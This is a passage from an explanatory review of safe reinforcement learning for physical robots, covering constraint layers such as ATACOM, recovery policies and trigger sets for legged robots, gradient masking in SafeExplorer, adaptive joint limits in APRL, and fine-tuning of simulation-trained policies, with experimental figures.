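*A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024) describes a public 2023 contest on the same task, in which teams chose their own methods and received penalty points for breaking limits. Policies that had learned safety from penalties could comply in familiar situations but sometimes failed catastrophically in unfamiliar ones. Teams that relied more on engineered components, such as explicit kinematics, kept within the limits better. Before the best three teams played on the real table, the organisers, who include ATACOM's developers,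 had to add another safety layer and tune the systems by hand. All three teams still played considerably worse than in simulation.

### Letting the robot back away

The original method slows movement away from a limit as much as movement towards it. With β = 2, a point 1 cm from the wall that is commanded to retreat at 1 m/s moves at only 2 cm/s. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) correct this in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their version calculates whether the proposed action would bring the robot closer to each limit and ignores the limits the robot is moving away from. With a perfect model, the safety guarantee is unchanged.

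In simulated air hockey with the seven-jointed arm, agents using the new version learned faster, hit the puck harder and scored more often than agents using the original. Violations were close to zero with both versions, although the faster movements caused a few small ones because the model left out the motor torques and the tracking controller. An agent with no constraints could not learn this task. On a drone task and one version of the three-jointed task, an unconstrained agent performed better, but its final policy still broke the limits. Magliano and colleagues leave learning from scratch on the real table to future work.

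### Reusing the constraints with another policy

Because the constraints are separate from the policy, engineers can apply them to a policy that somebody else trained. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) does this with two robot foundation models, which are large networks trained on demonstrations from many tasks. One of them, Octo, learned air hockey from safe demonstrations but still violated the limits heavily in simulation. When ATACOM processed its actions, Octo stayed within the limits and scored about as often. The combination also worked on the real table, though less well than in simulation.

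The other model, π0, controlled an arm that picked up objects and put them in a box. Without ATACOM, the arm often hit the table or knocked over obstacles. ATACOM prevented this and increased the average time for a successful attempt only from 23 to 25 seconds. The arm succeeded slightly less often in the two harder tasks and more often in the easiest, where avoiding the table helped it line up its grip.

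The second experiment needed more preparation than the air hockey one because the obstacles changed. Cameras measured the scene, software separated the objects, and the researchers themselves drew the boxes around the obstacles.

### Dangers that do not fit the formulas

Tölle and colleagues say the key limitation of their approach is that the constraints must be known in advance, since nobody can list every danger in an open-ended setting. Even a known danger may have no usable formula. A mallet's position can be calculated from the arm's seven joint angles, but no such equation predicts when a loose load will spill. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) eases part of this problem by training a network to estimate the distance to complicated shapes and using that estimate as the constraint function, though a person still has to decide which objects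 the robot must avoid.

People and other machines add a second difficulty, because the robot cannot control them. Liu and colleagues simulated a robot crossing an area with ten obstacles that circled at up to one and a half times the robot's own top speed. Given the exact speed of every obstacle, the robot reached its target without a collision in 87% of runs. The rate fell to 58% when the robot estimated the speeds from noisy position readings, and to 24% when it assumed the obstacles were standing still. When the obstacles moved at up to half the robot's top speed, the rates were 100%, 93% and 55%.

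Some of these failures come from looking only one step ahead. Robohub gives the example of prey that avoids each predator at every moment but ends up surrounded. The method also assumes that some command can satisfy all the constraints at once, which fails if obstacles close in from several sides. An engineer could write a stricter constraint that keeps the robot out of such traps, but this requires a reachability calculation that quickly becomes too large for complex robots.

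### Constraints that replace the reward

Writing constraints takes work, but it can save engineers from having to tune a reward. Many robot tasks have several goals, which engineers usually combine into one reward by giving each a weight, found by trial and error. In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) instead remove the reward and describe the task entirely with constraints.

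Their robot, Sony's Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs with wheels. Its task is to stand up from an arbitrary pose without damaging itself, which requires all six legs to work together. The researchers wrote five kinds of constraint:

- At the end, each hip angle is within 0.001 radians of its target and each knee position within 1 mm.
- The robot never falls over.
- Its body never touches the floor.
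- No hip joint turns faster than 2 radians per second.
- At the end, the body is level.

Training starts from a constrained Markov decision process with the reward set to zero. The agent then maximises

λ₁C₁ + λ₂C₂ + …

where each C is the expected discounted sum of a function that measures how well the robot meets one constraint, with a negative total meaning that it falls short. Each λ acts as a weight, but the learning algorithm sets it. The algorithm raises λ while the robot fails to meet the constraint and lowers it once the robot does so with room to spare. During training, the weight for falling over settled early because the robot soon learned to stay upright. The weight for keeping level rose at first and then fell, which shifted the emphasis to constraints the robot was still breaking.

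Ishihara and colleagues also designed five conventional reward functions, but the simulated robot did not learn to reach the upright pose with any of them. For a fair comparison, they trained the constraint-based policy with only the first two kinds of constraint, and the robot reached the pose. They then moved a policy trained with all five kinds to the real robot without further training. The robot stood up from all 19 starting poses they tried, including nine difficult ones with the knees extended.

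Five failed rewards are a small sample, and the researchers do not claim that every reward would fail. Engineers still had to choose the thresholds and a suitable algorithm, since two existing algorithms failed to learn the task from the same constraints. But unlike a reward weight, which has no physical meaning outside the training run, a threshold such as 2 radians per second is a physical quantity, so an engineer can choose it based on what the hardware tolerates.

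These constraints are also weaker than ATACOM's, because they apply to averages and the robot can break them while it learns. Even after training, the simulated robot's body touched the floor 0.6% of the time on average, although the limit was zero.

The method suits tasks with a definite standard of success, such as reaching a pose. For tasks with no natural threshold, such as walking as fast as possible, Ishihara and colleagues suggest combining constraints with a reward.

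## Walking robots with a hand-set danger zone and a rescue controller

A walking robot needs a recovery policy to keep it upright, whereas an air hockey robot can slow to a halt when its mallet nears the edge of the table. Engineers can't compute a walking robot's unsafe set exactly, so they estimate its boundary by hand.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, trained four-legged robots this way at Google. A learner policy practises the task, and a recovery policy takes over when the robot comes close to falling. There were four tasks:

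- Efficient gait: walk while using as little energy as possible.
- Catwalk: walk with the left and right feet close together.
- Two-leg balance: balance on two diagonally opposite feet.
- Pacing: swing both legs on the same side together while matching a target speed.

The researchers ran every task in simulation on a model of Laikago, a 24 kg robot, and every task except pacing on a real A1, which weighs 12.7 kg.

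### Where the recovery policy takes over

The robot counts as fallen if its body is less than 0.1 m above the ground. Around this failure set, the researchers drew a larger trigger set, which contains the states where the recovery policy takes over. Laikago is in the trigger set if it breaks any of these limits:

| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Body height | 0.4 to 0.55 m |
| Tilt, sideways or forwards | up to 0.26 radians (about 15°) |
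| Sideways speed | up to 0.5 m/s |
| Speed of sideways tilting | up to 0.5 radians per second |

The A1 is smaller, so its height range is 0.2 to 0.3 m. The other limits are the same.

Yang and colleagues based the limits on the capture point, the spot where a moving robot would have to step to stop. In a simple textbook model, the capture point of a body at height z moving at speed v is v√(z/g) away, where g is gravitational acceleration. For Laikago at 0.45 m and 0.5 m/s, that is about 0.11 m. They chose initial limits that kept the capture point within 0.15 m for Laikago and 0.1 m for the A1. They then adjusted the limits on the real A1 while a random policy moved it, looking for a trigger set that prevented falls.

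Yang and colleagues trained the recovery policy in simulation before the learner started, disturbing the simulated robot at random and rewarding it for standing still at the right height. They report on their project page that the recovery policy places the feet 63% wider apart than normal, which steadies the robot quickly.

Each policy chooses features of the gait, such as the stepping frequency, and a conventional controller calculates the motor torques. This controller makes the robot more stable and leaves the agent with fewer quantities to learn.

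### When the learner gets control back

The simplest rule, returning control to the learner as soon as the robot leaves the trigger set, can disrupt learning. The robot might be only just within its limits, so the learner could push it straight back out, and control would keep switching between the two policies.

Yang and colleagues therefore simulate the next w steps with the learner in control, and return control only if none of the predicted states is in the trigger set. In full, the recovery policy acts at step t if either of these conditions holds:

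- The robot is in the trigger set.
- The recovery policy acted at step t − 1, and the simulation predicts that the learner would enter the trigger set within w steps.

Each step lasts 0.016 seconds. Suppose the recovery policy has reduced the robot's tilt to 0.25 radians, but the learner's gait would increase it by 0.1 radians per second. With w = 0, the learner gets control immediately, and the tilt crosses the 0.26 limit a tenth of a second later. With w = 10, the simulation covers 0.16 seconds, so the recovery policy keeps control until the tilt is below 0.244 radians. With w = 20, it keeps control until the tilt is below 0.228.

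The simulation runs only after a takeover. While the learner is in control, it can go up to the edge of the trigger set, so it can still explore states close to danger.

To make the simulation fast, the researchers treat the robot as a single body pushed by its feet. Twelve numbers give the body's position, its orientation and how fast each is changing. The model is linear, meaning it calculates the next state as As + Ba, where s is the current state, a is the action, and A and B are matrices.

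They also prove a bound on how much an inexact model can worsen a robot's tracking of a known safe path. The bound on the extra error, relative to tracking with an exact model, grows in proportion to the number of steps. The proof assumes that the true dynamics are also linear, which they aren't for a legged robot, and it limits the tracking error, not the number of falls.

### Two ways to be more cautious

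Engineers can make this system more cautious by simulating further ahead or by tightening the trigger set. Yang and colleagues tried both on the simulated catwalk, with five training runs per setting. They first varied w:

| Steps simulated (w) | Falls | Uses of the recovery policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 551 ± 84 | 106,280 ± 4,921 | 1,517 ± 282 |
| 5 | 548 ± 87 | 104,532 ± 15,496 | 1,677 ± 32 |
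| 10 | 335 ± 34 | 116,155 ± 55,715 | 1,575 ± 275 |
| 15 | 299 ± 86 | 157,285 ± 5,085 | 1,506 ± 229 |
| 20 | 204 ± 20 | 194,198 ± 5,114 | 1,433 ± 307 |

Raising w from 0 to 20 cut falls by 63%, far more than the spread between runs. The recovery policy acted 83% more often, so the learner had less freedom. Mean reward dropped by 84 points, but the spread was around 300, so it's unclear whether the longer simulation reduced reward. Five steps (0.08 seconds) were too few to prevent falls.

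They then kept w at 10 and tightened the limits on sideways speed and sideways tilting:

| Limit on both (m/s and rad/s) | Falls | Uses of the recovery policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 335 | 116,155 ± 55,715 | 1,575 ± 275 |
| 0.375 | 313 ± 32 | 141,488 ± 16,536 | 1,525 ± 180 |
| 0.25 | 275 ± 137 | 246,651 ± 25,982 | 677 ± 154 |

The strictest limits cut mean reward by more than half, a drop much larger than the spread. They may also have reduced falls, but the evidence is uncertain. Falls went from 335 to 275, but the spread for 275 is 137, and the paper gives the spread for 335 as 34 in one place and 234 in another.

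On these averages, simulating 20 steps ahead led to fewer falls, fewer uses of the recovery policy and twice the reward compared with the strictest trigger set. A likely reason is that a tight limit on sideways movement applies all the time, even when the robot is swaying harmlessly, while the simulation only delays the learner's return after a takeover.

The recovery policy also has to suit the task. With the default settings, the robot fell in 2.5% of training runs on the catwalk, 7.2% in two-leg balance and 9.5% in pacing. Balancing on two legs is inherently unstable. In pacing, the recovery policy uses a different gait from the learner, and the sudden change makes the robot wobble.

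### Learning on the real robot

The A1 learned the efficient gait and the catwalk from scratch. For two-leg balance, which needs more practice, it started with a policy trained in simulation.

| Task | Practice | Falls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient gait | 45 min | 0 | 34% less energy than its standard trot |
| Catwalk | 29 min | 0 | Feet 9 cm apart, 41% closer than normal |
| Two-leg balance | 28 min | 4 | Up to four jumps on two legs, compared with one or two before |

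The paper reports "less than 5" falls for two-leg balance. The exact number comes from Google's blog post about the project, *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022). The practice times exclude battery changes and the robot's walks back to its starting point. With those walks included, the tasks took 94, 87 and 115 minutes. The robot walked back by itself, and nobody had to pick it up during the efficient gait and catwalk tasks.

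For efficient gait, the recovery policy's share of the steps fell from 20% to almost zero, so the learner was eventually walking safely with little help. For two-leg balance, its share fell only from 82.5% to 67.5%, so the low number of falls is weak evidence that the learner could balance safely on its own.

Yang and colleagues also tested Recovery RL, an earlier method in which the recovery policy takes over when a safety critic estimates that the risk of failure is too high. The robot did not fall under either method during the 4,000 steps of data collection for the first catwalk update. But under Recovery RL, the recovery policy acted in 75.6% of those steps, leaving the learner in control for only about a quarter of them. With the hand-set trigger, the recovery policy acted in 6.8%.

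The safety critic was overcautious because the researchers had trained it in simulation on a policy designed to fall as often as possible, so its estimates reflected the worst possible learner instead of the actual one. This overcaution did not make the simulated robot safer. On the catwalk, Recovery RL used the recovery policy about four times as often as the hand-set trigger did at its default setting, yet the robot fell 603 times, compared with 335 with the trigger.

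The comparison on the real robot gave the hand-set trigger an advantage, though, because the researchers had adjusted its limits on that robot, while the safety critic came straight from simulation. The result is stronger evidence against this critic than against learned triggers in general.

### What the researchers set by hand

On the real robot, simulating ahead took too much computing time, so Yang and colleagues set w to 0 and had the recovery policy act for a fixed one second after each takeover instead of using the rule for returning control. The evidence that simulating ahead reduces falls therefore comes only from simulation.

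They also replaced the learned recovery policy with a conventional controller whose settings they had tuned in simulation. This controller worked better on the real robot, possibly because it had fewer settings that could be wrong there.

The trigger set needed the most care. When the researchers made it too loose in two-leg balance, the recovery policy took over too late to get the feet into a wide stance, and the robot fell. They tuned the limits for one robot and one recovery controller, so a different robot or a weaker controller would need new limits. The reported falls cover only the learning phase, not any that happened while the researchers were adjusting the limits. In the blog post, Yang acknowledges that the researchers tuned some of the switching settings heuristically and suggests that software could adjust them as learning progresses.

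The researchers did not need an exact unsafe set, a detailed model of the legs or labelled examples of falls. But they gave up the guarantee that an exact model would have provided, and the recovery policy sometimes failed to save the robot.

### Why takeovers distort learning

A recovery policy protects the robot but complicates the learning. Many reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the policy in training chose every action in its data. If θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters and R for the total reward of a run, the basic update is

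∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) · R ]

The term ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in θ that makes action aₜ more likely in state sₜ. Multiplying it by R raises the probability of actions that came before a high reward.

During a takeover, the recovery policy chooses the actions. Suppose the robot tips slightly on the catwalk, the recovery policy makes it take a wide step, and the run ends with a reward of 10. The learner would have chosen that step with a probability of only 0.1. If the algorithm treats the step as the learner's own choice, and a single logistic parameter sets its probability, the update to that parameter is (1 − 0.1) × 10 = 9.

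The correct update is zero because the learner never acts in that state, so changing its preference there would not change the reward. The error also spreads to other states, because one network chooses the actions for all of them. As a result, the learner becomes more likely to take wide steps when walking normally, although its task is to keep its feet close together.

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, correct this by leaving the recovery steps out of the sum. If "safe region" means the states where the learner is in control, the update becomes

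∇J_mix(θ) = E[ Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) · R ], summed only over steps t where sₜ is in the safe region

where J_mix is the expected reward when the learner and the recovery policy share control. They call this masking.

The formula follows from the probability of a whole run. Take a run of three steps in which the recovery policy, written μ, controls the second. Its probability is

p(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · μ(a₂ | s₂) · P(s₃ | s₂, a₂) · π(a₃ | s₃)

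Here p is the probability of the starting state, and P is the probability of each move to the next state. Only the two factors with π depend on θ. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to θ removes the terms without π. This leaves ∇log π(a₁ | s₁) + ∇log π(a₃ | s₃), with no term for the recovery step.

The learner can still be penalized for getting into danger, because R covers the whole run. If the recovery policy fails and the robot falls, R is low, and the update discourages the actions that led to the takeover.

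The usual way to correct for actions chosen by another policy is to weight each one by the learner's probability density for that action divided by the other policy's. This doesn't work if the recovery policy always chooses the same action in a given state, because it then has no probability density to divide by. When Daneshmand and colleagues tried a capped version of these weights with a randomised recovery policy, the reward on one simulated robot was 40% lower than with masking.

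Yang and colleagues instead stored the action the learner had proposed, even though the robot never carried it out, and subtracted 1 from the reward for each recovery step. Daneshmand and colleagues count this as a source of bias too. In the exact formula, however, these entries mainly add noise. They cancel out on average because a proposal that was never carried out cannot affect the reward.

Masking is exact only if the state alone determines when the recovery policy acts. This rules out a shield that reacts to the agent's proposed action, since changing θ also changes how often the shield intervenes. It also rules out Yang and colleagues' rule for returning control, which depends on what the learner would do next. The version on the real A1, with its fixed one-second takeovers, meets the condition if the state includes the time left in the takeover.

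### A safe region that grows

SafeExplorer also needs a designer to set the safe region. It contains every state within a distance d of the normal standing pose. For Go1, a four-legged robot with twelve joints, the distance is

√( (z − 0.3)² + roll² + pitch² )

where z is the body height in metres, roll is the sideways tilt and pitch is the forward or backward tilt, both in radians. The software increases d steadily during training. At the right height, the robot may tilt by about 3° at first and by roughly 10° at the end. It only counts as fallen if it tilts past 60° or its height leaves a set range, so the recovery policy usually takes over well before a fall.

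Daneshmand and colleagues compared this schedule with safe regions of constant size. In the smallest region, the simulated four-legged robot Ant fell only 4 times but earned a reward of 990, about what it gets for staying upright in place for a whole run. In the largest region, it fell 25,700 times. With the growing region, it fell 866 times and earned 2,698. On Go1, however, a medium-sized constant region led to 390 falls and the growing one to 830, for nearly the same reward. The growing region mainly saved the researchers from searching for the right size.

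### How many falls SafeExplorer prevents

Daneshmand and colleagues tested SafeExplorer in simulation on Go1, Ant and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane. They built it on PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and compared it with PPO alone, using ten training runs each. The last column below also counts falls that happened while training the recovery policy.

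| Robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction including recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15.3 | 255 times | 21.3 times |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

SafeExplorer matched or exceeded PPO's reward on all three robots. The large reductions in falls apply if a recovery policy already exists. Training one first and using it only once avoids far fewer falls in total. However, the falls during that training could happen in a simulator or on a padded rig, where they do less damage, and several later training runs can share the same recovery policy.

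Even the lower fall counts would be too high for most real robots. The Go1 fell 830 times over 16 million steps, or about 44 hours of movement. The A1 learned each of its tasks in under an hour of practice, but it relied on the engineered gait controller, while the Go1 policy set a target position for every joint.

By the end of training, HalfCheetah and Ant hardly needed the recovery policy. Go1 still used it in about 5% of steps and earned 11% less reward without it, so the researchers recommend leaving it in place after training.

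Masking was not enough to produce these results. The experiments on Ant, whose recovery policy fails in 8.7% of takeovers, show this most clearly:

| Version | Reward | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery steps included | 1,364 | 4,505 |
| Recovery steps masked | 222 | 50,011 |
| Masked, with corrected value estimates | 174 | 35,481 |
| Full SafeExplorer | 2,698 | 866 |

Removing the bias alone made the results on Ant much worse, although the number of falls varied widely between runs. A masked update gives the learner no direct information about how to act in danger. The corrected value estimates, which the software calculates from how each takeover ended, did not solve this. SafeExplorer therefore also trains the learner to imitate the recovery policy, but only in takeovers that succeeded. The version that included the recovery steps earned more reward than SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah and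 Go1, but it fell 11 times as often on HalfCheetah and 3.4 times as often on Go1.

The researchers also tested two algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes, with a limit of 0.05 falls per episode. Both met the limit on HalfCheetah, where the robot fell about as rarely as with SafeExplorer but earned less reward. Neither met it on Ant or Go1. With CPO, one of the two algorithms, Go1 was falling in about 96% of episodes by the end of training, and it fell more often over all of training than with plain PPO.

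### When a recovery policy makes things worse

A fourth simulated robot, the two-legged Walker2D, falls quickly and is hard to save. To measure the quality of a recovery policy, Daneshmand and colleagues collected 200 states from which the robot would almost certainly have fallen and counted how often the policy saved it. They then trained the robot with recovery policies of different quality and the same safe region:

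| Recovery policy | Falls during training | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Saves 97% | 9,634 | 636 |
| None | 37,954 | 848 |
| Saves 72% | 120,080 | 29 |
| Saves 58% | 115,608 | 30 |

A recovery policy that saved the robot 72% of the time led to about three times as many falls as using no recovery policy. Because the safe region was small, the recovery policy took over constantly, which gave it many chances to fail and left the learner with little useful practice. Even the best recovery policy reduced the reward by a quarter. The researchers recommend measuring a recovery policy's success rate before any training on the task, because the test takes little computing time and predicted the outcome better than the reward the policy had earned in its own training.

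A good recovery policy also needs a well-chosen boundary. An earlier version used a distance measure that did not match how Walker2D falls. When the robot's body dropped straight down, the measured distance never rose above about 0.55, but the boundary grew past that value during training. In 61% of this version's falls, the recovery policy never took over during the episode.

Some newer robots can get up after a fall, which makes preventing every fall less important. *ReLoco* (2026) describes a single policy that makes the humanoid robot Tiangong 3.0 walk, run and stand up again, without a separate recovery controller. The policy did no further learning after the researchers transferred it to the robot. They kicked the standing robot 47 times. It stayed on its feet five times, and its hardware protection activated immediately eight times. In the other 34 cases, it fell and got up by itself.

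## Walking robots that learn without a rescue controller

Engineers can do without a recovery policy if the robot can withstand falls. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers built three systems in which a four-legged robot learned to walk in the real world without one. To reduce falls, one system constrained how far the body could tilt, another set narrow joint limits, and the third used joint limits that widened as the robot learned.

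### A constraint on tilt

In an earlier project at Google, people had to step in hundreds of times during a single training run because the robot kept falling over or walking out of the training area. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) tried to remove the need for this help. Their robot, Minitaur, weighs about 7 kg and has eight motors, which swing its legs only forwards and backwards.

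The robot learned to walk in opposite directions together, such as forwards and backwards, so that it would stay in the training area. Each direction had its own policy. Before each attempt, a program picked the direction that pointed towards the centre of the area. This works as long as a half-trained policy usually moves the robot slightly in the right direction. After 10 to 20 attempts, the robot typically moved at least 1 cm.

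To reduce falls, they used a constrained Markov decision process with the safety function

f = min( 15° − |pitch|, 30° − |roll| )

whose expected value must not drop below zero. If the robot leans 10° forwards and 20° sideways, f is 5°. If it leans 20° forwards, f is at most −5°. The algorithm learns to predict future values of f and adds them to the predicted reward with a weight λ, which it adjusts during training, much as in the standing-up task of Ishihara and colleagues.

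On flat ground, Minitaur learned to walk forwards and backwards in about 1.5 hours. Nobody had to touch it in two of the three training runs, and in the third a person freed it from a corner twice. Training took 5.5 hours on a soft mattress and 4.5 hours on doormats with crevices. People had to step in 20 to 30 times on these surfaces, mostly because the training areas were smaller.

The evidence on falls comes from simulation, where the robot fell about 40 times with the constraint and over 100 times without it. It fell even less often with a well-chosen fixed penalty instead of the constraint, but finding that penalty takes many training runs, which would wear out a real robot.

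The system still needed a hand-designed controller to stand the robot up after a fall. Getting up took more than 12 seconds, longer than a whole walking attempt.

### Narrow joint limits

Minitaur is a simpler robot than the A1, which Yang and colleagues used. The A1 has three motors in each leg, so a random policy can topple it in many more ways. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) made learning on the A1 practical by restricting its movements. The policy picks a target angle for each joint 20 times per second, and each target can differ from a default standing pose by at most 0.2 radians (11°) for the joint that moves the leg sideways and 0.4 radians (23°) for the other two. In simulation, the agent reached its target speed with these limits but made no progress without them.

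The real A1 learned to walk from scratch in about 20 minutes on each of five surfaces: foam mats, a memory foam mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail. On the mats, the researchers repeated the training four times, and it worked every time. An attempt ended when the robot tilted by more than 30°, and a reset policy from an earlier project stood it back up. A person lifted and turned the robot whenever it was about to leave the training area, according to the project page, *walk in the park*.

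The researchers adjusted several details by hand after watching the robot fail. The default pose from simulation caused too many failures, so they bent the legs more. They also corrected the reward, which at first measured speed in the direction the robot's body pointed. The robot had learned to dive onto its head, because a body tipping towards the floor moves quickly in the direction it points. They fixed this by measuring speed along the ground instead.

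### Joint limits that widen with experience

Fixed joint limits have the same drawback as the one-metre rule for the cart. They prevent accidents early in training, but they also rule out long strides that a robot could take safely once it has learned to balance. In *Grow Your Limits*, Smith, Cao and Levine (2023) address this with APRL (adaptive policy regularization), which starts with tight limits and relaxes them during training. They tested it on a real Go1.

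APRL does not block large movements outright. It changes what the policy learns to prefer. Let aᵢ be the target for joint i, measured from the standing pose and scaled to the joint's range, and let ε be the current limit. Training adjusts the policy to maximise

E[ Q(s, a) − σ Σᵢ max(0, |aᵢ| − ε) ]

where Q(s, a) is a learned estimate of the future reward after action a in state s, the sum covers all the joints, and σ is a fixed weight of 10. Smith and colleagues call this expression the actor loss. Movements within the limit carry no penalty. Suppose ε is 0.3 and the policy considers an action with targets of 0.35 for one joint and 0.5 for another. The penalty is 10 × (0.05 + 0.2) = 2.5, so the policy learns to choose this action only if it promises at least 2.5 more reward than the best action within the limit.

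The limit itself changes as the robot moves. After every step, the software does the following:

1. A dynamics model, trained on the robot's own data, predicts the state the robot should have reached.
2. The software compares the prediction with the state the robot actually reached.
3. If the error is below a threshold, the limit grows by a small constant amount.
4. If the error reaches the threshold, the software cuts the limit by 10%, and growth starts again from there.

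The limit falls much faster than it rises. Suppose it starts at 0.2 and is due to reach 1 after 40,000 steps. After 10,000 steps it is 0.4. If the robot then walks onto a mattress and the model predicts badly ten times in a row, the limit drops to 0.14 within half a second. It then takes about ten minutes to return to 0.4.

The prediction error measures how unfamiliar a situation is, which is only a rough guide to danger. The limit shrinks after a harmless surprise but not when the model correctly predicts a fall.

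APRL also resets its neural networks to random values at intervals and retrains them on the stored data, because networks that train too heavily on early data become worse at learning from later data. The reset causes a temporary drop in speed, visible halfway through training on the real robot.

### What fixed limits cost

Smith and colleagues trained the Go1 on flat ground for about 80 minutes each with APRL and with the fixed limits from *A Walk in the Park*. The robot with fixed limits learned faster at first but levelled off at 0.44 m/s, while the APRL robot reached 0.62 m/s. Training with fixed limits also levelled off in simulation, at about 0.5 m/s, so the limits were probably the cause rather than a fault in the real robot. The researchers also tried to train the real robot without limits, but it moved too violently for them to collect even a small amount of data.

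They then tested both policies in new conditions without further training. The APRL robot crossed a slippery ramp and a patch of grass about twice as fast as the restricted robot, and a memory foam mattress almost four times as fast. The APRL robot lifted its feet higher than the restricted robot, which had learned to drag its feet and slide. That gait works on a smooth floor but not on a surface that gives way.

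The exception was a test in which the researchers locked the thigh joint of the right hind leg. In that test the restricted policy walked considerably better, possibly because a gait with small movements depends less on any one joint, though the paper does not test this explanation. After 3,000 more training steps, or about three minutes, the APRL robot had caught up. The same amount of practice also made it faster on grass and on the mattress, but not on the ramp.

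### Testing the parts of APRL

In simulation, Smith and colleagues could also train without any limits, which showed how fast the robot could become. APRL came close to that speed with far fewer falls. They then changed one part of the method at a time:

| Change to APRL | Result |
|---|---|
| The limit grows steadily and ignores prediction errors | Too many falls for a real robot |
| The software clips actions at the limit instead of penalising them | Even more falls |
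| The reward includes a penalty on the size of every action | High reward, but the robot does not walk forwards |

The form of the penalty probably explains the last result. APRL does not penalize movements within the limit, whereas this penalty applies to every movement, so a robot can keep it low by hardly moving.

The researchers also tried the constrained approach of Ha and colleagues, with a safety critic that predicted falls. The critic needed tens of thousands of steps of data to make useful predictions. At 20 steps per second, even 20,000 steps take 17 minutes, about as long as the A1 needed to learn to walk, so the critic came too late to prevent the early falls. A limit on movement works from the first step because it relies on the existing knowledge that small movements around a standing pose rarely topple a four-legged robot.

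This test was harder than Ha and colleagues' test. Their function f gives a reading at every step, long before the robot falls, while a critic that predicts falls must be trained to link each fall to actions taken some time earlier. Their robot, Minitaur, also has fewer joints.

### Faster learning with fixed limits

Later work complicates the case against fixed limits. In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) trained a 12 kg robot called HoneyBadger from scratch with a more efficient learning algorithm, which let the policy act 40 times per second. They compared a policy that set joint targets within a fixed range around the standing pose with one that adjusted a pre-programmed trot.

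| Task | Control | Top speed | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards, office floor | Joint targets | 0.85 m/s | 15 |
| Forwards, office floor | Adjusted trot | 0.3 m/s | 38 |
| Forwards, cobblestones | Joint targets | 0.25 m/s | 19 |
| Forwards, cobblestones | Adjusted trot | 0.33 m/s | 39 |
| Any direction, cobblestones | Joint targets | None (stood still) | 6 |
| Any direction, cobblestones | Adjusted trot | 0.25 m/s forwards, 0.15 m/s sideways | 43 |

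The fastest policy needed about eight minutes of movement to learn, but the whole session took 25 minutes because a person had to reset the robot after falls and turn it round at the edge of the training area.

A speed of 0.85 m/s within fixed limits is well above the restricted Go1's 0.44 m/s. The robots, algorithms and measurements differ, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that top speed under fixed limits depends on how well engineers choose those limits. APRL's advantage is that nobody has to find the right limits in advance.

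The adjusted trot never fell in simulation, yet it had the most falls in each real-world comparison between the two. A safety mechanism that kept the joints from reaching their limits triggered repeatedly and caused many unnecessary falls. The run with the fewest falls was the least useful because the robot only learned to stand.

### Starting from a policy trained in simulation

Most of the newer projects avoid the clumsy first minutes by training a policy in simulation and then improving it on the real robot. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) justifies this partly on safety grounds, since learning from scratch on a real machine is likely to be dangerous and slow. The paper reports more than 100 training runs on a Go1, a robot arm and a small race car.

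Further training can ruin a policy that already works. The learned reward estimate, Q, comes from the simulator, so it overrates some actions in the real world. The policy then learns to prefer those actions, which take the robot into states where the estimate is even less accurate. For a walking robot, further training could therefore cause falls that the original policy would have avoided.

The remedy is to correct the estimate before changing the policy. To do this, As and colleagues updated Q 20 times for every policy update and made the policy updates smaller. If each update removes a tenth of the error in Q, 90% of the error remains after one update but only 12% after 20. With the usual single Q update per policy update, none of the three robots improved. Collecting some data with the original policy before training also helped on the Go1 and the car. People still had to reset the robots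 and keep them safe.

Other researchers limit how far the policy itself can change. *SLowRL* (Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues, 2026) freezes the simulation-trained networks and adds a small correction to each layer. If W₀ is a layer's original table of weights, the new table is W₀ + BA, where B is a single column of numbers and A is a single row. A layer with 256 inputs and 128 outputs has 32,768 weights, but training adjusts only the 384 numbers in B and A.

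SLowRL also brings back the recovery policy and a hand-designed safe region. On a jumping task, a Go2 robot failed an average of 69 times per run over four training runs when the researchers retrained all the weights without a recovery policy. The average fell to 17.5 when they added one, and to two when they also restricted training to the small correction. For trotting, the averages were 14.25, 7.5 and zero. It is unclear whether these failures happened in simulation or on the real robot, and the comparison does not include the small correction without a recovery policy. On the real robot, an hour of practice with SLowRL raised the average reward for jumping from −19 to −7, while full retraining with the recovery policy levelled off near −15.

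*SHOES* (Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka, 2026) uses no recovery policy. The researchers put shoes on a Go2, which changed its balance and grip, and let it adapt for 30,000 steps, or ten minutes of walking. The original policy stays frozen. A small added network can multiply each of the policy's internal signals by between 0.5 and 1.5 and shift it by at most 0.5, and a second module makes a fixed adjustment to the joint targets. Neither module changes anything at first, so the robot starts with its existing gait. These bounds limit how far the policy can move from one that already walks, unlike those in APRL, which limit how far the joints can move from a standing pose.

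When commanded to walk backwards at 0.3 m/s, the robot reached 0.10 m/s in shoes before training and 0.25 m/s afterwards, compared with 0.15 m/s on bare feet. Nobody had to use the emergency stop during training. The robot stayed within its 3 by 2 metre area because the software always directed it towards a point inside, much as Ha and colleagues had done with Minitaur.

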